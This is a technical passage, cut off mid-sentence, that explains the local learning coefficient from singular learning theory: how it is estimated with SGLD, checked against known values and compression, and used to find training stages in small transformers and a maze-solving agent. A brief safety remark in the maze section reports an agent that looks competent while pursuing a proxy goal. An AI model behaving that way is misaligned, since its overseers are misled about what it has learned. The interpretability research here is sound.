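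The posterior probability of a neighbourhood $U$ of $w^*$ is proportional to

$$Z_n(U)=\int_U e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw,$$

where $n$ is the number of data points, $L_n$ is the empirical loss and $\varphi$ is the prior. The quantity $F_n(U)=-\ln Z_n(U)$ is the free energy, a term borrowed from physics. Weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than $1/n$ add almost nothing to the integral. What remains is roughly $e^{-nL_n(w^*)}$ times the volume $V(1/n)$, and this volume is proportional to $n^{-\lambda}(\ln n)^{m-1}$. Taking the negative logarithm gives Watanabe's expansion:

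$$F_n(U)=nL_n(w^*)+\lambda\ln n-(m-1)\ln\ln n+O(1).$$

Now compare two solutions, $A$ and $B$. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, subtract their free energies to obtain the posterior odds, which to leading order are

$$\frac{p(A)}{p(B)}\approx e^{\,n(L_B-L_A)}\;n^{\,\lambda_B-\lambda_A}.$$

If the two solutions have equal loss, the first factor is 1 and the odds favour the solution with the lower LLC. With a million data points, a difference of 2 in the LLC gives odds of about $10^{12}$ to 1.

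When the losses differ, the first factor eventually dominates because it grows exponentially with the number of data points. Suppose $A$ has an LLC lower by 100 than $B$ but a loss higher by 0.001. The posterior puts more weight on $A$ up to about 1.4 million data points and more on $B$ after that. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, caution that this switch occurs as the dataset grows, whereas training a network for longer leaves the dataset fixed.

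### The estimator

Lau and colleagues sample from a local posterior with two adjustable strengths:

$$p(w)\propto\exp\left\{-n\beta L_n(w)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\right\}.$$

The inverse temperature $\beta$ sets how strongly the distribution favours low loss. The localisation strength $\gamma$ penalises distance from the trained weights and replaces the hard edge of the ball. The estimate is the average excess loss of the samples, multiplied by $n\beta$:

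$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}\left[L_n(w)\right]-L_n(w^*)\right).$$

We can see why this works by setting $t=n\beta$ and ignoring the penalty. The volume law implies that the integral of $e^{-t(L-L^*)}$ near the minimum is proportional to $t^{-\lambda}$, up to logarithmic factors. The average excess loss is minus the derivative of the logarithm of this integral with respect to $t$, which is $\lambda/t$. Multiplying by $t$ gives $\lambda$.

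Lau and colleagues set $\beta=1/\ln n$, following a 2013 result by Watanabe. At that temperature, the samples' average total loss $nL_n$ exceeds that of $w^*$ by $\lambda\ln n$, the second term of the free energy. For a million data points, $n\beta$ is about 72,000, so an LLC of 1,000 corresponds to an average excess loss of only 0.014 per data point.

The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to gradient steps. A chain starts at the trained weights. At each step, the program picks a mini-batch, a small random subset of the data, and computes the gradient of its loss $L_{\text{batch}}$. It then applies the update

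$$w_{k+1}=w_k-\frac{\eta}{2}\left[n\beta\,\nabla L_{\text{batch}}(w_k)+\gamma(w_k-w^*)\right]+\sqrt{\eta}\,\xi_k,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\xi_k$ is a vector of standard normal noise. The loss climbs at first and then levels off. The program discards the climb, known as burn-in, and averages the remaining losses. Some experiments run several chains from the same starting point, because the spread between them shows how stable the estimate is.

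| Setting | Too small | Too large |
|---|---|---|
| Step size $\eta$ | the chain has not spread out by the end, and the estimate is too low | numerical errors push the estimate up or make the chain diverge |
| Number of steps | the loss is still climbing, and the estimate is too low | computing time is wasted |
| Localisation $\gamma$ | the chain may wander to a region of lower loss, and the estimate can turn negative | the penalty drowns out the loss, and the samples no longer reflect its shape |

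The inverse temperature sets the scale of the measurement. Raising $n\beta$ confines the samples to weights with a smaller excess loss. Its interplay with $\gamma$ is easy to calculate for a direction with curvature $h$, which contributes

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h+\gamma}$$

to the estimate. The contribution is close to one half when $n\beta h$ is much larger than $\gamma$ and close to zero when it is much smaller. The estimator therefore counts curved directions with a soft threshold at $h=\gamma/(n\beta)$.

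The LLC does not depend on the choice of coordinates, but its estimate may, because the estimator's penalty uses ordinary distance in weight space. Extreme rescaling also makes the loss so steep in some directions that plain SGLD needs impractically small steps. Lau and colleagues rescaled neighbouring layers of small ReLU networks over eight orders of magnitude and found that the estimate stayed constant, but only after they set a separate step size for each group of weights by hand.

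### Networks with known coefficients

The best test of the estimator uses deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several weight matrices in sequence, with no activation functions between them. These networks can compute only linear functions, but their minima form complicated crossing surfaces. Miki Aoyagi published a formula for their learning coefficients in 2024, so estimates can be checked against it. For two 100 × 100 matrices whose correct output is always zero, the formula gives 3,750, which is below half the number of weights (10,000). A single 100 × 100 matrix can compute the same functions and has a coefficient of 5,000, so adding the second matrix lowers the LLC here even though it doubles the number of weights.

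Lau and colleagues generated between 54 and 100 random networks at each of six sizes, from about a thousand weights to 100 million. Their estimates closely followed Aoyagi's values, both at known minima and at minima that gradient descent found. The comparison was inexact because Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest coefficient among all the best weight settings, while the estimates came from randomly chosen ones, whose coefficients could have been higher.

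Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, closed this gap by building networks whose coefficient at the chosen point is known exactly. They tested five samplers at the most degenerate points of networks with up to about 100 million weights. At more typical points, they tested only networks with about 10,000 weights, because the exact calculation becomes too slow for larger ones. SGLD was accurate at the typical points, but its estimates were too low and more scattered at the most degenerate ones. Increasing its step size mostly caused more runs to fail. Underestimating the coefficient makes degenerate solutions look even more degenerate, which could exaggerate differences between networks.

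A variant called RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD adapts the step size of each weight to its recent gradients. In the larger networks, it worked over a wider range of step sizes than plain SGLD and ranked the networks by LLC more reliably. On one attention head of a small language model, where the true coefficient is unknown, the variant returned no number when the step size was too large. This is more useful than the plausible but wrong number that plain SGLD could return. However, the variant had its own bias toward estimates that were too high at typical points of the small networks, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for it.

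There is also no proof that the sampling works. Existing convergence theorems for SGLD assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows with distance, and Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that deep linear networks with two or more layers violate such limits. These networks also lack some kinds of degeneracy. Their LLC is always half the number of directions that lead away from the local set of minima, whereas in other models, such as $w_1^2w_2^4$, it can be lower. Good results on this benchmark therefore don't show that the sampling works in the hardest cases.

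Few exact LLC values are known for networks with nonlinear activations. Cullen and colleagues derive a formula for networks with one hidden layer and squared activations. At a typical solution, a hidden neuron with $d$ incoming and $p$ outgoing weights adds $(d+p-1)/2$ to the LLC, up to a limit set by the number of different functions the network can express. The $-1$ appears because the neuron's weights can be rescaled without changing the network's output. If some neurons are duplicates or inactive, only the distinct active ones contribute, provided further conditions hold.

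*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) covers smoother activations, but gives an upper bound on the LLC instead of its exact value. The bound applies to networks with one hidden layer, at certain singular points where some hidden neurons are redundant. Kurumadani explains the bound using the analogy of a budget. The redundant neurons' incoming weights are the budget, and the terms in the activation's power series are items priced by their order. Twice the redundant neurons' contribution to the LLC is at most the number of items the budget can buy.

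For example, Kurumadani's bound can be calculated for a network with one input, one output and the swish activation, a smooth relative of ReLU whose series has terms of order 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Ten redundant neurons with all their weights at zero give a total of 10 to divide among these orders, lowest first. The first three terms use 7, and the remaining 3 covers half of the fourth. Each full term adds 0.5 to the LLC, so the neurons add at most 1.75. In a regular model, their 20 weights would add 10. The bound matches previously known values for networks with one input but can be too high for two or more. An estimate well above the bound would reveal a sampling error, but the bound does not apply to transformers.

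### Compression as a check on large models

No one knows the true LLC of a large language model, so estimates of it can only be checked indirectly. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) compares them with how far a model can be compressed before its loss rises by a fixed amount.

They first prove a theorem about message length. Suppose a sender and a receiver share a network architecture, and the sender wants to transmit $n$ data points. The sender first describes a setting of the network's weights, then encodes the data using that network's predictions. Describing the weights more precisely takes more bits but shortens the encoded data. The best compromise allows an error of about $1/n$. A solution whose neighbourhood has volume $V(1/n)$ then needs a description of length about $-\ln V(1/n)$, because solutions that take up more of the weight space get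 shorter codes. To leading order, the message exceeds the ideal length by $\lambda\ln n$, the same term as in the free energy.

The proof assumes independent data from a distribution that the network can match exactly. A language model trained on text does not meet these conditions, so for such models the link between LLC and compression remains an empirical question.

Urdshals and colleagues examined how the LLC relates to compressibility in the Pythia models, a family of open language models with saved checkpoints from throughout training. They compressed the models using methods including quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, and factorisation, which replaces a weight matrix with a product of smaller ones. Models with higher LLC estimates were generally harder to compress. For quantisation, the LLC was linearly related to the number of bits over a large fraction of training.

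The largest model had 6.9 billion weights, about seventy times as many as the largest deep linear networks with known coefficients. None of the other studies discussed here estimates an LLC for a larger model. The agreement is unlikely to be an artefact of SGLD, because compression doesn't use a sampler. It is better evidence for comparisons between checkpoints than for the absolute numbers, since estimates that were all wrong by the same constant factor would produce an equally straight line.

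### Noise from mini-batches

Mini-batches introduce two kinds of noise. One affects the gradients that move the chain, and the other affects the losses that the program records along the way. The recorded losses are correct on average, so their noise does little harm to an estimate based on the mean. It matters more for an alternative estimator that Toru Imai proposed in 2019, which replaces the mean excess loss with a variance:

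$$\hat\lambda_{\mathrm{var}}=(n\beta)^2\,\mathrm{Var}\left[L_n(w)\right].$$

Imai's version does not need the loss at $w^*$. This helps in the middle of training, when the network has not reached a minimum and a sampling chain may find losses lower than the one it started from. But the variance of mini-batch losses also includes differences between batches. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) corrects for this by evaluating several independent batches at each sampled weight setting and subtracting the variation among their losses.

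Cai tested the correction on five training runs of a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance at epoch 40 (after 40 passes through the training data). The uncorrected variance fell between epochs 40 and 100 in every run, while the corrected variance dipped in mid-training and then rose again, so the uncorrected figures were wrong about the direction of the change.

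Cai notes that the correction has limits. If the loss around a checkpoint is linear with gradient $g$, the usual estimate is $-(n\beta)^2\lVert g\rVert^2/\gamma$, and the variance estimate is the same number with a plus sign. Neither value is an LLC, and both depend on $\gamma$.

Cai's method also does not reduce the noise in the gradients. The variance this noise adds to each step scales with $\eta^2$, while the variance from the deliberate noise scales with $\eta$. Smaller steps therefore reduce the problem but need longer chains. Lau and colleagues compared SGLD with a sampler that uses the full dataset at every step. Their results agreed for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, but the network had only two hidden layers of twenty neurons, so the size of the bias in large models is still unknown.

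### Weight decay

Most networks are trained with weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. In its simplest form, it adds a penalty $\alpha\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the loss. The penalty curves upwards in every direction, so it seems to remove the exactly flat directions that the theory relies on.

It does remove them from the penalised loss. In the two-weight network, again with both inputs equally likely, the penalised loss is

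$$\tfrac12(aw-6)^2+\alpha(a^2+w^2).$$

For small $\alpha$, the minimum of the penalized loss shrinks from a curve to the single point where $a=w$ and $aw=6-2\alpha$. The curvature along the previously flat direction becomes $4\alpha$, and the LLC rises from 1/2 to 1, as in a regular model. Treating weight decay as a Bayesian prior does not avoid this, because a prior stays fixed as data accumulate, whereas a penalty added to the average loss is multiplied by $n$ in the posterior.

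The usual solution is to measure the loss without the weight decay penalty. Lau and colleagues did this for ResNet18 image classifiers trained with several strengths of weight decay. Models trained with stronger decay had lower LLCs. The data loss therefore still had measurable flat directions, and weight decay had apparently led training towards more degenerate solutions.

Sampling the data loss has a drawback, because a network trained with weight decay is generally not at a minimum of that loss. In the example, the data loss at the trained point is $2\alpha^2$ above its minimum. A chain that samples the data loss moves down to the curve $aw=6$, which lowers the estimate by $2\alpha^2n\beta$. The true value is 1/2, and at $n\beta=72{,}000$ the estimate falls by about 0.14 for $\alpha=0.001$ but by 1,440 for $\alpha=0.1$. A stronger $\gamma$ would keep the chain near the trained point, but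 the estimate would then reflect less of the geometry. Some of the drop in LLC under strong weight decay could therefore come from starting the chain above the minimum of the data loss.

### Measurements at a finite scale

The LLC is defined in the limit of zero tolerance, but every actual measurement uses a finite $n\beta$. This difference is more than rounding error because a real network may have directions that are almost but not exactly flat, and these count as fully curved in the limit.

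With $n\beta=72{,}000$ and $\gamma=1$, a direction with curvature $10^{-6}$ adds one half to the true LLC but only 0.03 to the estimate. Errors also arise when the flatness is exact. For $w_1^2w_2^2$ on the square, the true value is 0.5, but a perfect sampler with no penalty would return 0.41 at $n\beta=10^4$ and 0.45 at $n\beta=10^8$, because the effect of the logarithmic factor in the volume shrinks very slowly as $n\beta$ grows.

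An estimate is therefore best read as an effective number of constrained directions at a stated scale. This is arguably more useful for interpretability than the limit, since a direction that hardly affects the loss under realistic perturbations probably plays little part in the computation. But this interpretation loses some of the theory's guarantees, including exact independence of coordinates, and the number depends on the sampler settings. For ResNet18, Lau and colleagues compare only estimates made with the same settings. They also report an LLC of around 1,000 for a digit classifier with 1.9 million weights. That figure came from chains of only 400 steps, and chains that are too short underestimate the LLC, so it is safer to use the figure to compare training methods, as they do, than to count the weights that matter.

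A network's measured flatness can also depend on the scale at which it is measured. In *Dataset Complexity Shapes Finite-Distance Loss Geometry in Neural Networks*, Bae and Jeong (2026) estimated how much low-loss volume lies at each distance from trained networks of about 2,500 weights. They used a loss that included weight decay and varied how thoroughly the two classes of training examples were mixed. With more mixing, the low-loss volume shrank faster close to the trained network, but farther out it changed at nearly the same slow rate for every dataset. They conclude that no single local measure of flatness can summarise this pattern. Their results also show that weight decay does not erase the data's influence on the landscape at finite distances.

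### What one number leaves out

Even a perfect measurement of the LLC would not determine the network's structure. The strip and the cross have the same LLC, although the minima form a smooth line in the strip and two crossing lines in the cross. Their multiplicities differ, but the standard estimator does not estimate multiplicity.

The majority vote among three copies of a bit, whose loss is the square of $w_1w_2+w_1w_3+w_2w_3$, has an LLC of 3/4. The program that reads a single copy has an LLC of 1/2, so the LLC distinguishes the two programs. But a loss of $w_1^2+w_2^4$ also has an LLC of 3/4, and it involves no voting or spare copies. Someone who didn't know the program therefore could not infer error correction from an LLC of 3/4.

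In larger networks, there are more ways to arrive at the same LLC. When the loss is a sum of terms that depend on separate groups of weights, their LLCs add, so two parts with coefficients of 10 and 30 give the same total as two parts with 20 each. In the squared-activation networks, a lower LLC can mean that neurons have become inactive or that they have become copies of one another. An LLC for the whole network also doesn't show where in the network a change took place. Researchers learn more by tracking the LLC over training or restricting it to one attention head, but they still need other evidence to identify the computation involved.

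## Following structure as it forms during training

A series of LLC estimates can show when a network changed during training. Researchers save the weights at many points in training (checkpoints) and estimate the LLC at each one. They mark where the LLC curve turns or levels off, and call each stretch between two marks a developmental stage. They then use other measurements to check whether the network's behaviour and its parts changed during the same stages.

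The free energy formula gives a reason to expect stages, because the posterior can switch from a simple solution to a more complex and more accurate one as data accumulate. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) call this switch a Bayesian phase transition, and they call a move from one plateau of the loss to another during ordinary training a dynamical transition. They compared the two in a network small enough to work out the main solutions exactly.

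### Polygons in a toy model

The toy model of superposition, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022, squeezes several numbers through a narrower layer and tries to recover them. (Superposition is the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions.) With six inputs and two hidden dimensions, the output is

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx+b),$$

where $W$ is a 2 × 6 matrix and $b$ holds six biases. Only one entry of $x$ is nonzero at a time. Each column of $W$ is an arrow in the plane and stands for one input. Arrows that point in similar directions interfere with each other, so the main solutions spread them out into regular polygons. A hexagon represents all six inputs, while a pentagon represents five and ignores the sixth.

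| Solution | LLC | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.0687 |
| Pentagon with a constant guess for the sixth input | 8.5 | 0.0618 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

Counting constrained directions gives these LLCs. The network has 18 parameters, and rotating all the arrows together never changes the loss, so the hexagon has 17 constrained directions and an LLC of 17/2. In the plain pentagon, the two coordinates of the sixth arrow and its bias can also vary freely, which leaves 14 constrained directions. The other pentagon always outputs the sixth input's average value, 1/12, which lowers the loss but constrains those three parameters again.

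Chen and colleagues used these numbers to predict when the posterior moves from the pentagon to the hexagon. The two free energies are equal when

$$0.02055\,n = 1.5\ln n + 2.75 .$$

The left side is the hexagon's advantage in loss, and $1.5\ln n$ is the penalty for its higher LLC. The constant comes from the prior, which gives less probability to the hexagon's larger weights. The solution is $n\approx601$. Posterior samples for ten datasets at each size showed the hexagon overtaking the pentagon between 600 and 700 data points, so in this case known geometry correctly predicted which structure a Bayesian learner would have. Without the constant, the predicted size would be about 445, so the formula's two leading terms were not enough at this scale.

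Loss also fell as complexity rose in some runs of ordinary training. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs near four-sided solutions, so that training would pass through poor solutions first. In about a quarter of the runs, the loss dropped suddenly from one plateau to another. The plateaus matched solutions on their list, and the estimated LLC jumped at each drop, a pattern they call "opposing staircases". At its standard settings, the estimator returned negative values for the most degenerate solutions but still ranked them correctly. Researchers had already seen loss fall as complexity rose in deep linear networks, using cruder measures of complexity such as matrix rank, so the staircases alone aren't evidence that the LLC is a better measure.

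### Stages in two small transformers

Nobody has a list of solutions for a language model. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) therefore started from the LLC curve. They used it alone to divide training into stages, then looked for changes in each stage.

One of their models was an attention-only language model (LM) with about 3 million weights. It had two layers of eight attention heads, an architecture already known to form induction circuits. The other was a transformer with about 50,000 weights that learned linear regression (LR) in context. Each input was a list of examples $(x,y)$ that followed a hidden linear rule with some noise, and the model had to infer the rule from the earlier examples to predict the next $y$. Estimating the LLC across all checkpoints of the language model took about 200 GPU-hours.

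| Stage | Training steps | Measured change |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | predictions come close to the best possible from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | the model learns common sequences of three and four tokens and starts to use position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | two first-layer heads begin to attend to the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | two second-layer heads become induction heads, and in-context learning improves |
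| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | none found |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | the model learns to predict zero, the best guess without context |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | the model learns to infer the rule from the examples |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | predictions get worse on unusually large inputs, and many normalisation weights go to zero |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | the same collapse reaches earlier layers |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | none found |

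Hoogland and colleagues scored previous-token heads by feeding the model random sequences and recording how much each head attended to the token just before the current one. They scored induction heads by repeating a token later in a random sequence and recording how much the head attended back to its first appearance. Their score for in-context learning is the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, so a more negative score means the model gains more from a long context.

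The LLC falls in LM3, LR3 and LR4, although the regression model keeps improving on typical inputs. Hoogland and colleagues partly explain the regression model's falls by normalisation weights going to zero. The output then stops depending on many other weights, which adds flat directions. For LM3, they only suggest that the heads had begun to interact. The falls matter because theories in which training adds one piece of complexity after another don't account for them.

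Stages and structures also match only loosely. The heads that later formed the induction circuit began reading from and writing to shared directions during LM2, before this was visible in their attention patterns or the model's outputs. The circuit then formed over LM3 and LM4. LM5 covers two-thirds of the training run, and the LLC estimates there were too noisy to support any conclusion about further stages.

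### One head or one kind of data at a time

To locate changes within the network, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, estimated the LLC of single components. They split the weights into a chosen component $v$ and the rest $u$, froze the rest at its trained values $u^*$, and sampled from

$$p(v)\propto\exp\left\{-n\beta L'_n(u^*,v)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert v-v^*\rVert^2\right\}.$$

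The loss $L'_n$ can use the training data or another dataset, such as computer code. Varying only some weights gives a weight-refined LLC, and changing the data gives a data-refined one. The sampler needs only a small change, since it updates only the chosen weights and keeps the others fixed.

Wang and colleagues applied this to the 16 heads of the same language model. To label the heads independently, they replaced each head's output with its average and examined the 1,000 predictions that worsened most. They found two previous-token heads, one head that attends to the current token, two induction heads, and eleven "multigram" heads, which complete memorised sequences such as set phrases and pairs of brackets.

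The curves of these types diverged during training. In the second layer, every clustering algorithm that Wang and colleagues tried separated the two induction heads from the six multigram heads. In the first layer, one multigram head landed among the previous-token and current-token heads when there were two groups, and the result depended on the algorithm when there were three. They chose the number of groups by eye, because standard measures of cluster quality did not work well with only eight curves per layer. They report that their chosen groups coincide with the head types, but choosing by eye makes that agreement somewhat weaker evidence. They also say that they could not have grouped the heads confidently from the final values alone.

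Multigram heads with a higher final LLC had memorised more sequences. Induction heads had low values, which is what one would expect from a short rule that works for any token.

More persuasive evidence came from testing a prediction. At the end of training, the two induction heads had nearly identical LLCs on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher LLC on code. Wang and colleagues inferred that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. When they ablated each head, the predictions that worsened most without this head involved more punctuation and special characters than those that worsened most without the other. The LLC curves on code also suggested that the two heads formed several thousand steps apart, and ablations during training confirmed the order.

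Wang and colleagues also used the method to find a circuit. They measured LLCs using the predictions of a one-layer transformer, which can learn only simple sequences, as the data. The LLCs of the first-layer multigram heads dropped from about LM3 onwards, which suggested that these heads were switching from simple sequences to another role. The researchers then blocked the path from these heads to a second-layer head that closes brackets. By the end of training, this impaired the model greatly on nested brackets but only slightly on unnested ones. The geometry drew attention to these heads, but the intervention on activations showed what they were doing.

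Three further training runs gave similar curves. The groups fitted to the original run mostly carried over to the new runs, but in one run a previous-token head fell into the current-token group, and in another the current-token head did not stand out.

### Grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training data early, performs badly on new data for a long time, and then improves rapidly. The training loss is low before and after this improvement, so the LLC term in the free energy could determine whether a memorising or a generalising solution is favoured. Cullen and colleagues describe grokking as a competition between the regions of weight space that contain these two solutions. In their experiments, changes in the LLC during training tracked the onset of generalisation and correlated with how severe the grokking was under different training settings.

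Held-out accuracy already shows when a network starts to generalise, and measuring it takes far less compute than estimating the LLC. The LLC would add more if it explained or forecast the delay before generalisation. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) raises the question of how far the free energy can predict when a model will grok, which a correlation between curves does not answer.

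### An agent that looks for cheese

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the theory to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards instead of correct answers. They replace the loss with regret, the gap between the reward an agent's policy earns on average and the most any policy could earn. They prove a free energy formula in terms of regret, provided that no possible episode earns more than an optimal policy would expect from the same start. The condition holds when the environment has no randomness after the start and the network can represent an optimal policy.

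The agent is a mouse on an 11 × 11 grid. It earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, and a larger one for reaching it quickly. In the main runs, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random place in the rest. Training typically passed through three phases.

| Phase | What the mouse does | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
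| 2 | heads for the top-left corner, taking the cheese if it lies on the way | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | goes straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

The averages come from 25 models. Regret fell sharply at each transition while the LLC rose. The opposing staircases therefore appeared again in a convolutional network trained on rewards.

This design avoids one weakness of the transformer study. Elliott and colleagues assigned the phases by measuring how far the agent's policy was from each pattern of behaviour, without using the LLC. The grid has only 14,520 states, so they could also compute the regret exactly. However, they chose the training settings that most often produced two transitions. When they gave delayed rewards more weight, some runs went directly from phase 1 to phase 3. The LLC also varies so much within phases 2 and 3 that a single value would not reliably identify the phase.

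In every run, the LLC drifted down late in phase 3, while the policy hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as the network coming to represent the same policy in simpler ways. If they are right, the LLC detected an internal change that could not be seen in the network's behaviour. They propose using refined LLCs for individual layers to look for such changes.

They also draw a lesson for AI safety. If training had stopped in phase 2, the mouse would have seemed competent whenever the cheese was in the corner, although its policy was to go to the corner wherever the cheese was. The free energy formula gives a reason such a simple policy can persist despite its higher regret.

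### How much the timing proves

A stage boundary and a structural change can coincide without either explaining the other. Many things change in a network during training, and the stages are wide. Hoogland and colleagues searched for changes after drawing the boundaries, which gave them many chances to find something in each stage. They reported the two stages where they found nothing, and they say a causal link between degeneracy and structure has yet to be established.

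The boundaries between stages also depend on analysis choices. Hoogland and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the LLC estimates and look for boundaries where its slope against the logarithm of training time is zero. Peaks and troughs are easy to identify, but between two stages in which the LLC moves in the same direction, such as LR3 and LR4, the slope may never reach exactly zero, so they have to set a tolerance. They note that the result also depends on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and the use of logarithmic time.

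Sampler settings also seem to matter. When Wang and colleagues repeated the whole-network measurement on other datasets, the fall that defines LM3 lasted from about step 5,500 to step 8,000 on several of them, instead of from 6,500 to 8,500. They think this is most likely because they had raised $n\beta$ from 23 to 30.

These values of $n\beta$ are tiny compared with the theoretically recommended 72,000 for a million data points. Hoogland and colleagues lowered $n\beta$ because the recommended value requires very small sampling steps and much longer runs. With Wang and colleagues' settings of $n\beta=30$ and $\gamma=200$, the soft threshold described earlier lies at a curvature of about 6.7. A direction with curvature 1 then adds 0.07 to the estimate instead of 0.5. The curves therefore mostly track strongly curved directions, and could miss a change confined to gentler ones. The definition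 of the LLC also requires a minimum of the loss, and most checkpoints are not at one. The strong localisation keeps the estimates stable, but Hoogland and colleagues consider it an open problem why the method works at such points.

Hoogland and colleagues found stages LM1 to LM4 in all five of their language-model runs, and LR1 to LR5 in all five regression runs. Wang and colleagues trained three more language models in the same way, but some of the runs had no LM3 because the LLC of the whole network never fell at that point. The LLCs of the multigram heads still began to fall after LM2 in every run. Evidently, the whole network's LLC may not show a fall in some heads' LLCs when those of other heads are rising.

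Simpler measures reveal some of the same structure. The regression model's loss curve alone shows the boundaries on either side of LR2. The trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of its eigenvalues, takes about as much computation to estimate as the LLC and is easier to tune. In the language model, it showed the ends of LM1 and LM3 but did not show the end of LM2. In the regression model, the trace and the largest eigenvalues showed only one of the four boundaries. When measured for single heads, the trace partly separated the head types, though with more noise.

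Ablation came closer to matching the refined LLC. Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its output on a different text and recorded how much the loss rose. At the end of training, this ranked the heads in nearly the same order as the refined LLC, and ablation also takes less compute. The refined LLC separated one of the induction heads more clearly, while ablation better revealed one multigram head's unusual behavior early in training.

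The LLC's main advantage is that researchers can use it without knowing in advance what they are looking for. A previous-token score is useful only to someone who already suspects that previous-token heads exist. But after researchers use the LLC to pick out an interval or a head, they still need such a score or an ablation to identify what formed there.

### Does gradient descent follow the posterior?

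The explanation of why stages occur assumes that training resembles Bayesian learning. The two-weight network $a\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(wx)$ shows how the two can differ. The Bayesian posterior spreads along the curve $aw=6$, where the network makes no errors. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) stops at the first point it reaches on this curve, because the gradient there is zero for every mini-batch. With very small steps, $a^2-w^2$ stays constant during training as long as $w$ is positive, so the starting point alone determines where SGD stops.

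Earlier work identified conditions under which SGD would approximate Bayesian sampling. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) analyses SGD with a constant learning rate, which moves towards an optimum and then bounces around it. With suitable settings, the weights it visits while bouncing are distributed approximately like a posterior. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would behave like Langevin sampling if its gradient noise were the same everywhere and equally strong in all directions. Neither analysis applies to the two-weight network, because the noise vanishes along the whole curve.

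The strongest evidence that SGD agrees with the Bayesian posterior concerns functions rather than weights. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) samples extensively from standard networks and datasets. For many functions that fit the training set perfectly, it compares the probability that SGD ends at that function with the function's posterior probability. The two correlate well, and the paper concludes that SGD behaves like a Bayesian learner to first order, with smaller differences that depend on the optimiser. This supports the idea that large regions of weight space attract training. But the comparison, like Erdil's count, ignores how a network computes its function and covers only the end of training, so it doesn't show whether SGD and the posterior agree on internal structure or on the order in which structures appear.

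Chen and colleagues could check the order in their toy model. They propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that every dynamical transition in training has a matching transition in the posterior. Their analysis supports this for six of the eight kinds of transition they saw. It is inconclusive for the other two, because the matching transitions would occur at dataset sizes too small for the formula to be reliable. The test is not very demanding, because the two free energies will normally cross at some dataset size if the loss falls and the LLC rises. Finding a match therefore mostly confirms that the LLC rose.

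Not every transition in the posterior appears in SGD training. The posterior moves from the pentagon to the hexagon, but Chen and colleagues never saw SGD do so, even though they trained on 1,000 data points, where their formula favors the hexagon by about 1,700 to 1. They suggest that the two solutions may be far apart or separated by a barrier of high loss. Either would hinder SGD, which moves in small steps, but not the posterior, which covers the whole space.

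The stages with a falling LLC are a problem for the hypothesis itself. When both the loss and the LLC fall, as in LR3 and LR4, the later solution has the lower free energy at every dataset size, unless the smaller terms reverse the order. A Bayesian learner would then have no dataset size at which to switch from the earlier solution to the later one. Hoogland and colleagues note that a lower LLC reduces the free energy, so the direction of the change fits the theory, but they cannot fully explain its timing.

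The mismatch between training time and dataset size is a further difficulty. Elliott and colleagues treat the number of episodes their agent has seen as the dataset size, which is natural in reinforcement learning because each batch is new. They used this correspondence to predict that regret would fall in steps while the LLC rose, and the experiments matched this prediction. In the November 2026 version of their paper, they still describe the exact relation between the posterior and SGD as an open problem.

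## Changing basis to remove directions the network does not use

The LLC summarizes all the flat directions around a network in one number. In their 2024 paper on degeneracy, Bushnaq and colleagues instead propose finding those directions and removing them to help people understand the network's algorithm. If weights that don't affect the output obscure the ones that do, a description that leaves out the first kind should be easier to read.

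They first replace the training loss with a behavioral loss, the average squared distance between the outputs of the altered network and those of the original:

$$L_B(w)=\mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert f_w(x)-f_{w^*}(x)\rVert^2 .$$

Unlike the training loss, the behavioral loss always has a minimum at the trained weights $w^*$, and any other weights with zero behavioral loss give the same outputs on all the data. Bushnaq and colleagues define the effective parameter count as twice the LLC of the behavioral loss, measured at a finite tolerance $\varepsilon$. For the loss $c^2w^2+w^4$ with $c=0.01$, the count is about 1/2 at tolerances far above $10^{-8}$ and 1 at tolerances far below it, where the quadratic term dominates. They leave open how to choose $\varepsilon$, but suggest using the variation between seeds when comparing networks trained from different random seeds.

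### Three sources of degeneracy

A weight $w_{ij}$ carries the activation $h_j$ of one neuron to the input $p_i$ of a neuron in the next layer. By the chain rule, the output changes with this weight at the rate

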